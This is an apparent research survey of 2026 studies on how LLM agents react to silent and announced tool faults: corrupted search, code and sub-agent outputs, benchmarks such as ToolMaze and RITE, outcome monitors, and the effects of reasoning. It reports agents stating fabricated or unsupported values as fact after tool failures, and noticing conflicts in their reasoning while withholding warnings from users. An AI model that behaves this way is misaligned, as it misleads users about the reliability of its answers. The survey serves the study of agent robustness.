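Accuracy could collapse with two corrupted tools even if agents accepted each error no more often than before, because one error was enough to make the answer wrong. Each corrupted tool misled them about half the time or a little more. If the two errors were independent, agents would avoid both in 23 percent of runs with a sub-agent (0.509 × 0.450) and 18 percent of runs with a search (0.374 × 0.473). The actual accuracies were only slightly higher. The comparison is rough because agents did not always call both tools. For example, GPT-OSS-20B received both wrong values in only 10 of its 54 runs with the sub-agent.

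Override rates in these tests ranged from 48 to 66 percent, so the models could have produced many of the lost answers without any tools.

### The same wrong value from a tool or a user

Yang and colleagues tested whether the source of a wrong value matters by presenting it to six models in three ways. The value came from a tool the model had called, from the user, or from a passage in the prompt headed "Context". For search, the user's message introduced the results with "Here's what I found online:". The table gives adoption rates, with override rates in brackets.

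| How the model received the value | Search | Sub-agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| From its own tool call | 75.4% (66.7%) | 39.0% (26.0%) | 40.2% (39.4%) |
| From the user | 77.4% (71.1%) | 36.7% (25.6%) | 1.8% (0.2%) |
| Under a context heading | 82.7% (78.9%) | 37.4% (27.1%) | 3.8% (1.5%) |

Models adopted wrong code output much more often when it came from their own executor than when it came from the user. GPT-5.4 nano adopted 60.4 percent of the wrong numbers from its executor and 1.0 percent of those from the user. For search results and sub-agent reports, the source made little difference on average, although Gemma 4 31B adopted false search results more often from the user (83.7 percent) than from its own searches (66.0 percent).

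Yang and colleagues point out that the conditions differed not only in whether a result came from a code executor or a person, but also in whether the model had access to a tool and in how the interaction was structured. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that models trust a code executor far more than they trust people. The prompt instructed models with an executor to use it for the calculation. A model that receives only a number from a user has no executor, so it is more likely to do the calculation itself and notice the error.

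The results with correct numbers fit this explanation. When the user supplied the right number, the six models were roughly 97 percent accurate, only about 3 points lower than with a working executor, compared with an average of about 86 percent unaided. So they used the user's correct numbers to some extent, while rejecting nearly all the wrong ones.

This would also explain why presentation mattered so little for search. A model can check a product by recalculating it, but it can check the name of a chancellor only against what it remembers, whoever supplies the name.

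Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, did find that presentation made a difference when work was delegated. Agents adopted the same false report more often when it came as a sub-agent's tool result than when it came as a message from a fellow agent.

### Extra tool calls and missing warnings

Agents often made more tool calls when tool outputs were wrong than when they were right. The increase was clearest for code, where it appeared in nearly every model. Since the agents did not know which runs contained errors, something about the wrong values must have prompted the extra calls. But as with LaCour's rigged calculator, repeating the calculation only seemed to confirm the wrong value, so a suspicious agent could easily be reassured.

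Agents rarely warned the user that a tool might be unreliable, whether or not they suspected a problem. Across the search and code tasks, at every level of plausibility, only 4.2 percent of the answers that contained a wrong value included such a warning (1,085 of 25,659). Phrases such as "according to the search results" did not count as warnings.

Two thirds of the warnings came from Muse Glimmer, which included a warning with 53.3 percent of the wrong search answers it passed on. Without that model, the overall warning rate is 1.5 percent. DeepSeek V4 Flash warned users roughly 10 percent of the time on both tasks. GPT-5.4 nano adopted a wrong value in 2,462 runs and gave no warnings. Some models described the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the answer, so a missing warning does not always mean that the model noticed nothing.

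## Announced and silent faults compared in multi-step tasks

Yang and colleagues gave their agents only silent faults, so the adoption rates don't show how much an error message would have helped. Two other experiments from 2026 put announced and silent faults into the same multi-step tasks. Kraishan recorded whether agents noticed a fault and how the task ended, while Zhu and colleagues recorded whether agents found a way around the fault.

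### One fault in each task

Kraishan used 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use. In each task, a user makes typically five requests, and the agent manages files, trades shares, books travel or operates a vehicle in a simulation. Six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families attempted every task twice under each of five conditions: no fault, a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, and a silently corrupted value. A second round, in which two of the models had an extra instruction to check each result, brought the total to 1,920 trials. Each trial with a fault had only one, at a median of the third step, and the tasks take about seven tool calls to solve.

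| Condition | Agent treated the return as a problem | Same end state as a fault-free run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.01 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.47 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.85 |
| Silent corruption | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.56 |

Overall, agents detected 91.3 percent of the announced faults and 58.8 percent of the silent ones. The no-fault baseline of 26.8 percent covers only trials in which the call succeeded. Kraishan excluded trials in which the simulation itself produced an error, such as a failed login, because an agent would be right to report it.

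The baseline makes the gap wider than it first appears. Let h be the share of returns that agents treat as a problem when there is a fault, and f the share when there is none. If agents would have made the same unrelated complaints in both cases, the share d of faults that themselves prompted a reaction is

d = (h − f) / (1 − f)

This gives 88 percent for announced faults and 44 percent for silent ones. The silent figure is also less certain because, with only 24 tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval for the raw rate of 58.8 percent runs from 46 to 71 percent.

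The cleanest comparison is between timeouts and corrupted values, because both could affect whichever call came next. They took effect in 99 and 97 percent of trials, both at a median of step two, so the agents met them at about the same stage of nearly the same tasks. The agents detected 91.6 percent of the timeouts and 58.8 percent of the corrupted values. A missing tool or a renamed parameter has an effect only if the agent calls that particular tool, which happened in 71 and 74 percent of trials, at a median of step five. Which trials included these faults therefore depended partly on the agents' own choices.

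### Why the end states barely changed

Agents missed about four in ten of the corrupted values, yet their tasks ended in the expected state almost as often as they did without faults. Kraishan altered only the text that the agent read, not the simulated world, so a correct end state doesn't show that the agent caught the error. Suppose a car has 30 litres of fuel and the tool returns 40. An agent that passes on the wrong figure has misinformed its user, but the car still holds 30 litres, so the end state is correct. The state would differ only if the agent acted on the number, for example by buying too little fuel.

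The measure is also noisy. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state 84.4 percent of the time for the non-reasoning version of Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 41.7 percent of the time for three of the other models. Only the missing tool clearly lowered the rate, but this variation could easily hide a modest effect of corruption.

Agents recovered about equally often whether or not they noticed a fault: in 55.6 percent of trials when they treated the tool's output as a problem and 55.7 percent when they did not. That comparison mixes different types of fault, and corruption was both the hardest to notice and one of the easiest to recover from. Among trials with the same type of fault, agents that noticed it recovered somewhat more often, but part of that difference came from which models noticed it.

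Corrupted values and timeouts each added about half a step on average. Agents called the same tool at least three times in a row after 22.2 percent of the corrupted values and 21.4 percent of the timeouts. They nearly always changed the inputs, so few were stuck repeating an identical call.

### Grading what the agent reports

A test that grades the final answer would catch the wrong fuel reading. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) used such a test on four models working with real files, databases and a local web server. In one experiment, they kept the task and the faulty call the same and varied what the call returned: partial data, a valid but empty result, or a message that the data was unavailable.

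| What the tool returned | Correct answer | Wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact | Admitted failure or gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Partial data more than doubled the rate of confident wrong answers compared with an announced fault at the same point. DeepSeek V4 gave such answers in 25 percent of runs with partial data and in none with an announced fault. The rates were closer for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, at 37 percent with partial data and 33 percent with an announced fault.

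Kaynar and colleagues call these answers fabrications, but that word is slightly too strong for some of them. In one case, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The agent wrongly assumed that it had all the rows, but it didn't invent anything.

Agents can also miss a problem that is visible in the tool's output. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash single lookups that always failed. When the tool returned an error status, the model never misreported what had happened. When the tool returned an "ok" status with "[REDACTED]" in place of the value, in 45.3 percent of cases the model either presented an unsupported value or gave a false reason for withholding one.

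### ToolMaze and its four kinds of fault

Zhu and colleagues built ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools, to test whether agents can find another route when a tool fails. They describe each task as a graph of tool calls, with an arrow wherever one call needs the output of another. For instance, an agent must look up Apple's share price before converting it to euros.

The graphs have four levels of 100 tasks each. A C1 task is a single chain of calls with no alternatives. At C2, a different tool, or a few smaller tools used together, can replace one of the steps. At C3, the agent can swap one sequence of several tools for another. C4 tasks combine several such choices and take 11 calls on average, about twice as many as C1 tasks.

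Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault: announced transient, announced permanent, silent transient and silent permanent. If several tools can do the faulty step, the fault affects whichever one the agent tries first, so the agent can't avoid it by luck.

The recovery rate counts only runs in which the agent met the fault:

recovery rate = runs in which the agent met the fault and recovered / runs in which it met the fault

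Recovering means repeating the call successfully (which works only for transient faults), taking another valid route, or stopping and reporting the failure when no route exists. These are the average rates for nine models whose prompt warned them that tools might fail:

| | Transient fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Silent | 27.7% | 17.6% |

The gap between announced and silent faults is about 54 points for transient faults and 21 for permanent ones, an average of 37 points. The gap is smaller for permanent faults because agents handled those badly even with an error message, which left less room for performance to drop further.

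Without the warning, silent faults reduced completion to very low levels even in strong models. The table gives the share of all tasks completed.

| Model | No fault | Announced, transient | Silent, transient | Announced, transient, with warning | Silent, transient, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.00% | 49.00% | 5.75% | 75.50% | 27.75% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.75% | 60.00% | 8.00% | 66.25% | 14.75% |
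| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25% | 59.75% | 6.75% | 65.25% | 43.25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.75% | 68.00% | 12.00% | 71.25% | 25.50% |

With the warning, Sonnet 4.6 did almost as well on tasks with an announced transient fault as on tasks with no fault. It still failed more than 70% of tasks with a silent transient fault, although repeating one call would have produced the right value.

These completion rates look very different from Kraishan's end states, partly because the two studies define success differently. An agent that reads a wrong value and carries on can still leave Kraishan's simulation in the right state, but it fails in ToolMaze, where success requires a retry, a different route or a justified stop.

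### Impossible values and what the warning changed

The silent faults in ToolMaze are fairly easy to notice. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write them, with instructions to make each error obvious to a human or an AI and detectable by common sense, without outside checking. The examples in its instructions included a stock count of −5, a percentage of 150, an update dated before the record was created, and Tokyo's weather in reply to a question about Beijing. A lack of evidence therefore can't explain the agents' low recovery rates, as it could if a tool had given a plausible but wrong answer to a question about recent news.

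Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to over-trust in corrupted outputs. That is probably a large part of it, but they measured whether agents recovered from faults, not whether they detected them. In one of their examples, an agent recognised that the data was permanently corrupted and then called the next tool anyway. Both of their prompts also told agents never to replace a tool result with their own knowledge, so an agent that knew Beijing doesn't use the yen could not just correct the currency and continue.

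Besides asking agents to consider whether returned values were reasonable, the warning prompt mentioned that different combinations of tools might work and told agents to stop and report the problem if no approach could complete a step. The standard prompt required agents to complete every part of the task and didn't mention stopping. This difference matters most for permanent faults in a single chain, where stopping is the only right response. On those tasks, the warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 9 to 60 percent for announced faults and from 5 to 54 percent for silent ones. The increase was about as large when an error message was present, so much of it probably came from telling the model that it could stop.

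Zhu and colleagues used the warning only in runs with a fault, so their results can't show whether it also makes agents reject correct tool outputs.

More complicated tasks were not always harder. When a transient fault was silent, Sonnet 4.6 with the warning completed 8 percent of single-chain tasks, 51 percent of C2 tasks, and about a quarter of C3 and C4 tasks. In a single chain, the agent can recover only by repeating a call that appeared to succeed, but at C2 it can also try another tool.

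Larger models completed more tasks, but their ability to recover from faults grew more slowly. Across six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.85 points in fault-free completion and 4.88 points in recovery. The trend is loose, since three Qwen models with 27, 35 and 397 billion parameters all completed about 42 percent of the fault-free tasks. The slope therefore depends on differences between developers as well as size. The recovery figure averages all four kinds of fault, so it doesn't show how quickly resistance to silent faults improves with size.

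Another difficulty with designs like ToolMaze, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that each agent meets the fault at a different point and after different earlier steps, depending on how it has approached the task. Their test, RITE, avoids this by starting every agent from the same recorded history, which ends in a correct value, an announced failure or a silent error. RITE contains 167 matched sets of these histories, drawn from nine e-commerce workflows. Across ten models, silent errors cut the success rate to roughly half its level with correct values, and they were consistently harder to handle than announced failures. The difference in ToolMaze is therefore unlikely to be due only to when agents met the faults.

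### Adding a note to suspicious returns

If agents respond better to announced faults, a developer could try to turn silent faults into announced ones. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, did this with a program that derives simple rules from fault-free runs of other tasks and checks each tool return against them. For example, if a price has always been positive, a negative one breaks a rule, and so does a flight number that differs from the one the agent asked about. When a return breaks a rule, the program leaves the value in place and adds a note that identifies the problem and lists tools the agent could use to recover, though the agent can ignore the note.

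Panthi and Abdelfattah tested the notes on 80 of the harder ToolMaze tasks (C3 and C4), all with silent faults. Each model attempted every task once with the notes and once without. The prompt included ToolMaze's warning both times, so any gain from the notes was in addition to the warning's effect.

| Model | Completed without notes | Completed with notes | Tasks gained | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
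| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14 of 80 | 27 of 80 | 15 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 of 80 | 23 of 80 | 14 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 3 of 80 | 15 of 80 | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 5 of 80 | 25 of 80 | 21 | 1 |
| MiniMax M3 (separate replication) | 5 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 17 | 2 |

In the main test of four models, completion rose with the notes from 35 to 90 of 320 runs (10.9 to 28.1 percent), but agents still failed most runs. After receiving a note, they switched to a listed substitute about half the time and repeated the original call only 14 percent of the time.

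A follow-up with the two DeepSeek models suggests that the agents had trouble finding substitute tools, not just noticing errors. On 57 tasks, Panthi and Abdelfattah attached a general caution to every return, correct or not. The two models completed 29 of 114 runs with no caution, 30 with the caution alone, and 43 with the caution and the list of recovery tools. No tool description in ToolMaze names that tool's substitutes, so agents may have suspected a value without knowing where else to get it. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more, so it can't rule out a moderate benefit from the caution alone.

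Panthi and Abdelfattah also compared the notes with a second language model that reviewed each call before it ran. Over 160 runs, agents completed 29 without help, 35 with the reviewer and 53 with the notes. The reviewer multiplied the cost of the runs by about six, whereas the notes raised it by 7 percent.

The notes helped only where the fault would otherwise have blocked the task. In a simulated shop, when an order had an invalid status, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 6 of 50 tasks without the notes and 20 with them. When the payment didn't match the items in the order, it completed 35 of 50 either way. In ToolMaze tasks with no fault, completion was also the same with and without the notes, at 74 of 114, but five tasks that failed without the notes succeeded with them and five others did the reverse, so even an optional note can distract an agent that was doing well.

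The rules also catch some errors much better than others. They flagged 79.6 percent of ToolMaze's silent faults on the harder tasks and wrongly flagged 1.39 percent of correct returns. Panthi and Abdelfattah then tested the rules on faults based on real incidents and specified by someone who had not seen them. The rules flagged only about 46 percent of these faults. They usually caught wrong values in structured fields but missed most corruption inside ordinary-looking text, such as a cached error page returned as if it were content.

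The notes did not change overall completion in this last test, because agents completed about two thirds of the tasks without them, despite the faults. Some of those successes were doubtful. Panthi and Abdelfattah could trace the corrupted value in 122 of the runs without notes. It reached a later tool call or the final answer in at least 27 of them, and 17 of those 27 still counted as completed.

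## Reasoning models compared with their non-reasoning versions

In a 2024 experiment with a broken calculator, asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step doubled its score. Reasoning models write a chain of thought without being asked, so they might resist silent faults better than non-reasoning models. Two 2026 studies compared reasoning models with non-reasoning versions from the same family, and their results seem to conflict. Yang and colleagues found that the reasoning versions usually accepted fewer wrong values, while Kraishan found that they reported fewer faults.

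### Two Qwen models with and without thinking

The models Yang and colleagues tested included Qwen3 in two sizes, 30 and 235 billion parameters, each in a thinking and a non-thinking version.

| Corrupted output | Model | Adoption, no thinking | Adoption, thinking | Override, no thinking | Override, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, plausible answer | 30B | 81.9% | 63.1% | 75.2% | 38.5% |
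| Search, plausible answer | 235B | 75.7% | 57.7% | 66.4% | 44.1% |
| Sub-agent, false main claim | 30B | 42.2% | 32.5% | 21.5% | 24.0% |
| Sub-agent, false main claim | 235B | 38.6% | 35.5% | 21.4% | 22.7% |
| Code, smaller error | 30B | 52.2% | 39.4% | 52.2% | 37.0% |
| Code, smaller error | 235B | 37.9% | 19.2% | 34.0% | 17.0% |
| Code, larger error | 30B | 26.8% | 30.9% | 22.6% | 27.2% |
| Code, larger error | 235B | 20.4% | 9.8% | 18.8% | 8.1% |

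Thinking made both models less likely to adopt plausible wrong values from all three tools. With larger code errors, it lowered the larger model's adoption rate, but the smaller model's rate rose by 4.1 points. That rise could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the other three code differences almost certainly are not (p ≤ 0.0001). Yang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these differences, and no significance tests for the comparisons in search and sub-agent tasks.

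The override rates are harder to compare because they cover only the problems each version of a model could solve unaided, and these differed. The thinking versions solved about nine in ten of the arithmetic problems, and the non-thinking versions about two in three. For example, the two 30B versions adopted wrong products about equally often (54.7 percent without thinking and 55.3 percent with it), but their override rates were 95.2 and 55.3 percent respectively. The 95.2 percent rate covers at most 28 of the 50 multiplications. The slight rise in the sub-agent override rates could come from a single document, because each model could state the main claim of only about a quarter to a third of the 45 documents unaided.

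Thinking helped most when the model could use it to check the tool's output. It reduced the 235B model's adoption of wrong search answers from 70.7 to 41.8 percent for facts that never change, but only from 82.1 to 69.8 percent for fast-changing facts. Thinking cannot supply news from after a model's training. In the code task, the same model's adoption of wrong outputs fell from 37.3 to 6.0 percent for division, but only from 48.7 to 45.3 percent for powers, which are much harder to work out without a tool.

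### Three pairs with announced and silent faults

Kraishan compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, matching them by task, fault and run. The table gives the reasoning version's rate minus the non-reasoning version's, in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Family | Treated the return as a problem | Changed the next action | Reached the fault-free end state |
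|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | −6.2 (−11.4 to −1.2) | +4.3 (−2.3 to +11.8) | −1.9 (−9.0 to +4.9) |
| DeepSeek | −4.0 (−14.8 to +5.0) | +8.7 (−5.5 to +23.8) | −3.2 (−14.6 to +8.6) |
| Qwen | −16.6 (−27.2 to −6.2) | +17.8 (+11.3 to +24.2) | −2.5 (−15.3 to +10.1) |
| All 450 pairs | −9.3 (−14.3 to −5.3) | +10.4 (+5.6 to +15.7) | −2.4 (−9.3 to +4.5) |

Qwen shows the clearest difference, with a detection rate of 84.0 percent without reasoning and 67.5 percent with it. Claude's difference is smaller, and it is significant in the matched pairs but not when Kraishan analyses all of Claude's fault trials. DeepSeek's difference could easily be due to chance. Its reasoning model also had an unrelated handicap, writing a tool call as ordinary text in an average of 1.8 turns per trial, so that the call never ran.

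The measure counts any next call that differs from the faulty one in its tool or its inputs. Kraishan describes changing the next action as the adaptive response, but the measure also counts an agent that accepts a corrupted value and moves on to the next step, and it excludes one that sensibly repeats a call after a timeout.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the studies count. Suppose an agent receives a wrong number from a tool, works out the right one and reports it without mentioning the error. Yang and colleagues would count this as resisting the tool, but Kraishan would count it as failing to notice. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi saw agents do this in their mathematics test, so they treat their rate of stated detection as a lower bound.

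Kraishan's comparison also combines silent and announced faults. Only 374 of the 1,310 fault trials analysed involved a silent fault, and Kraishan does not break down the reasoning comparison by type of fault. Without that breakdown, the −9.3 points are not evidence about silent faults in particular. Over 450 pairs, the difference is a net 42 pairs, and at most 144 pairs had a silent fault (24 tasks, two runs and three families). If all 42 came from silent faults, the reasoning versions noticed those at least 29 points less often. If all 42 came from announced faults, reasoning made no difference to noticing silent ones. Kraishan's paper announces a public release of the scored trials, which would let anyone calculate the breakdown.

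Other explanations are plausible but untested. A reasoning model may express its doubts in its thinking and leave them out of the message that follows. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), which tested models on documents that contradict what they know, offers some indirect support. It found that Gemini and two open-weight models marked the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they wrote for the user. Claude did the opposite, so this explanation may fit Kraishan's result for Qwen better than the one for Claude.

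The length of the thinking may matter too. Kraishan allowed 2,048 thinking tokens, which may be too few to redo a long calculation. Yang and colleagues used a medium effort setting and allowed 16,000 to 24,000 output tokens, depending on the task. Neither study varied its limit. The tasks also differ. A model with a single sum to solve can spend all its thinking on it, while Kraishan's agents had to plan several more steps. Kraishan suggests that deliberation helps models come up with other actions more than it helps them check values.

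Both studies tested few models. Kraishan acknowledges that three pairs cannot establish a general property of reasoning models, and the pairs in the other study all come from a single family.

### Conflicts mentioned in the thinking text

The thinking text gives a more direct view of what a model noticed. Yang and colleagues had another model read the last stretch of reasoning in runs where the agent had adopted a plausible wrong value. The judge recorded whether the reasoning mentioned a conflict and whether it contained the correct value. These are the results for the two Qwen thinking models:

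| Task and model | Runs that adopted the value | Reasoning mentions a conflict | Reasoning contains the correct value | Answer warns the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 30B | 355 | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0% |
| Code, 235B | 173 | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |
| Search, 30B | 731 | 49.9% | 17.6% | 0.1% |
| Search, 235B | 670 | 59.3% | 28.5% | 0% |

The 235B model adopted a wrong number in 173 of its 900 code runs with smaller errors, and its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 166 of those 173. Its remaining errors therefore came mostly from how it settled the conflict. Even when siding with the code executor is reasonable, the model should tell the user about the disagreement.

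These percentages probably overstate how often the models recognised the actual fault. The judge counted remarks about formatting, rounding and failed execution as conflicts, and it counted the correct value even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. People who checked a sample of the search traces confirmed 84 percent of the conflicts the judge had marked. Yang and colleagues did not report a similar check for code. The analysis leaves out runs in which the model rejected the wrong value, so it doesn't show how often noticing a conflict led to the right answer. It also doesn't show whether thinking makes a model notice more, because there is no comparable text from the non-thinking versions.

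Yang and colleagues had only summaries of the GPT and Gemini models' reasoning, and often lacked even those. GPT-5.4 mini's summaries mentioned a conflict in 4.1 percent of the code runs in which it adopted a wrong value and had a readable summary. This could mean that the model rarely noticed conflicts, or that the summaries omitted the conflicts it noticed. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the reported rate of 66.7 percent represents two of only three summaries, since the other 211 runs had none. Full reasoning traces can also omit relevant information. Kraishan cites research in which reasoning models only sometimes mentioned the hints that had influenced their answers.

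### Tests that vary reasoning effort

A reasoning model can score higher with faulty tools simply because it is better at the task. Testing both versions with working tools as well helps show whether this is the reason. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for eight models, either with thinking turned on and off or in separate thinking and non-thinking versions. The faults included announced failures, missing data, wrong facts, misleading hints and irrelevant text. The table shows average scores over the eight pairs.

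| Benchmark | Thinking | Working tools | Faulty tools | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | off | 61.9% | 39.0% | 22.9 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | on | 69.4% | 46.5% | 22.9 |
| VitaBench (everyday services) | off | 40.1% | 29.5% | 10.6 |
| VitaBench (everyday services) | on | 43.3% | 32.8% | 10.5 |
| Search questions | off | 35.5% | 28.4% | 7.1 |
| Search questions | on | 38.3% | 29.9% | 8.4 |

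Thinking improved the scores but did not reduce the points lost to faults overall. On τ²-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5's loss fell from 23 points to 16 with thinking, while Qwen3-Max's rose from 23 to 31. The faults included silent and other kinds, so the averages could hide a benefit against silent ones. The method may also have disadvantaged reasoning models, because Wang and colleagues tuned the faults to mislead a strong reference agent, and their example of such an agent is the reasoning model o3.

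*Beyond Function Calling* (2026) reports that a thinking version of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its non-thinking counterpart by 4.7 points when tools were unreliable. That gain alone doesn't show that thinking makes a model more resistant to faults, because in *AgentNoiseBench* thinking gave about as large an advantage when tools worked.

Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, varied the effort setting of the same models. The models diagnosed faults in machine bearings from a summary of vibration data, then saw the data again with a wrong diagnosis from an outside source. Models sometimes change their answers for no reason, so Kim also repeated each question without the advice and subtracted the errors that this produced:

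H = P(wrong after advice | right at first) − P(wrong on repetition | right at first)

H is the percentage of correct answers a model abandons after bad advice minus the percentage it abandons on a plain repetition. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high did not reliably lower H for any of the five models tested. In a second task, four models diagnosed faults in a simulated chemical plant. Higher effort raised their unaided accuracy by 5.2 points (95 percent interval 2.2 to 8.2), but when they also saw a specialist program's diagnosis, their accuracy rose by only 2.2 points (−0.2 to 4.8). The advice in both tasks was a sentence in the prompt, so the models never called a tool.

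Reasoning also had small effects in other tests of false information in the prompt. According to *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025), turning on thinking raised Qwen's accuracy by 7 to 8 points when snippets in the prompt were helpful, but by only 2 to 3 points when they were misleading. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini received reports of software bugs that did not exist. It correctly left the code alone 61.5 percent of the time at the lowest reasoning effort and 65.8 percent at the highest, a difference within the margin of error.

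Reasoning can completely fail to stop a model from accepting a wrong tool output when the model has no workable way to check it. In *Derivation Depth Exposes Reasoning Failures in Tool-Augmented Music Analysis* (2026), the researchers reversed the conclusion in a tool's report on a piece of music. Every model tested followed the false conclusion every time, even when it also had the recording. These included Gemini 3.6 Flash, which reasons before it answers.

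*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that agents often verified their work more at higher effort settings, though the study did not corrupt any tools. What the model checks may matter more than how long it thinks. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi added a step that made agents reconsider their reasoning, tool use and answer before submitting. With this step, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 answered correctly in all 55 graded runs with a wrong tool result, compared with about three quarters of runs without it. In one case, a tool returned 88/5 for 2x² − 2 at x = 3. Sonnet worked out that the answer should be 16, flagged the error and repeated the call. In 11 of the 55 runs, however, the agent simply repeated the same call, which then returned the correct value.

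### Noticing, answering correctly and telling the user

It is not yet clear whether reasoning helps a model notice silent faults. The Qwen traces show that reasoning models often notice a conflict, but only Kraishan compared such models with their non-reasoning versions. Kraishan's measure misses doubts that a model doesn't state, and it counts announced faults together with silent ones.

There is better evidence that reasoning helps models answer correctly, at least when they can recall or work out the answer themselves. Qwen's gains on division and permanent facts are large, but they may not extend to other model families or to longer tasks, where reasoning mostly seems to raise performance both with and without faults.

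Reasoning has done little to make models warn the user. When the two Qwen models adopted wrong search answers, Yang and colleagues found warnings in 28 of 3,272 answers without thinking and in none of 2,446 with thinking. In code, thinking raised the 235B model's warning rate from 0.2 to 6.5 percent, but the 30B model's rate stayed near zero. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* calls it "flagged adoption" when a model marks a conflict but adopts the document's answer anyway, and found this most often in Gemini and Qwen models. Chat interfaces often hide the reasoning by default, so a user may never see a conflict that the model mentioned only in its reasoning.

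## Effects of one wrong result, or many, on the rest of a task

When an agent accepts a wrong value early in a task, its final answer can be wrong even if every later step is correct. Suppose an agent has to find out whether a family with 2,500 dollars can afford a carpet for a room that measures 12.5 by 8 metres. The carpet costs 24 dollars a square metre, and delivery costs 60 dollars. The calculator returns one wrong result, on the first step.

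| Step | Correct value | Value after one wrong return |
|---|---|---|
| Area: 12.5 × 8 | 100 | 110 |
| Carpet: area × 24 | 2,400 | 2,640 |
| With delivery: + 60 | 2,460 | 2,700 |
| Money left: 2,500 − total | 40 | −200 |

The calculator does the last three steps correctly, but the agent tells the family that they can't afford the carpet. Multiplication keeps the error at 10 percent and adding the delivery charge shrinks it slightly, but the subtraction turns a small surplus into a large deficit.

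A test that searched the final answer for the injected value would miss this failure, because 110 doesn't appear there. Grading each call against a fixed list of correct calls would mark 110 × 24 as an error, although it follows correctly from what the agent was told. An agent with no other way to learn the true area could then never appear to recover. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) points out this problem and proposes giving credit for calls that continue correctly from the value the agent has. It also reports that by the sixth step, small models had lost roughly 70 percent of their capability because of earlier mistakes, though these were their own and not a tool's.

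A wrong value can also change the agent's next action. In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) measured how likely Qwen3-8B, acting as a shop's customer-service agent, was to choose each possible action. They either replaced an order record with an error message or changed the order's status to another valid one. The error message changed the most likely action at 28 points in the tasks, and at 16 of them the model favoured reading the records again. The false status changed it at 15 points. The model favoured rereading at none of these, and at nine it favoured an action that would alter the shop's records. The model never carried these actions out, because the researchers replayed a fixed sequence of steps.

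Checking the later steps may not expose the original error. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that, among other things, compared the agent's answer with the data the agent had received. Across all faults, the monitor cut the rate of wrong answers stated as fact from 17.3 to 10.8 percent. When a tool had returned only part of the data, the rate fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent, because a total computed from half the rows is consistent with those rows.

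### One wrong result followed by correct ones

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a workshop paper from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, tests how often agents recover from a single wrong result. It uses HotpotQA, a set of questions that usually require facts from two Wikipedia articles. The researchers took runs that had ended in the right answer, replaced one tool result that the answer depended on with a wrong one, and let the agent continue with tools that worked correctly.

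They did this 3,175 times, with three models and six kinds of corruption. In 87.5 percent of the judged runs, the agent still reached the right answer. In 54.8 percent of the judged runs, it did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong, so well over half of the recoveries were silent. Depending on the condition, GPT-4.1 recovered in 94 to 98 percent of runs and Llama-3.3-70B in 71 to 78 percent. Agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence, but usually did not notice wrong evidence that was fluently written.

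An agent can recover without detecting the wrong result if a later search returns the right fact, or if it could already answer the question without the tool. Starting from successful runs also makes recovery more likely, because it excludes the questions that are hardest for the model.

### Correct, misleading and missing evidence

A tool that is wrong throughout the task does far more damage. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026; not the Zhang and colleagues who built RITE) asked whether an agent with such a tool would do better with no evidence at all. They kept the prompt, the available actions and the eight-step limit the same, and varied only whether the tool returned correct evidence, misleading evidence or none.

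| Task | Model | Correct | None | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (F1) | Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| HotpotQA (F1) | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA (F1) | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA (F1) | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, checking claims (accuracy) | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER, checking claims (accuracy) | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |
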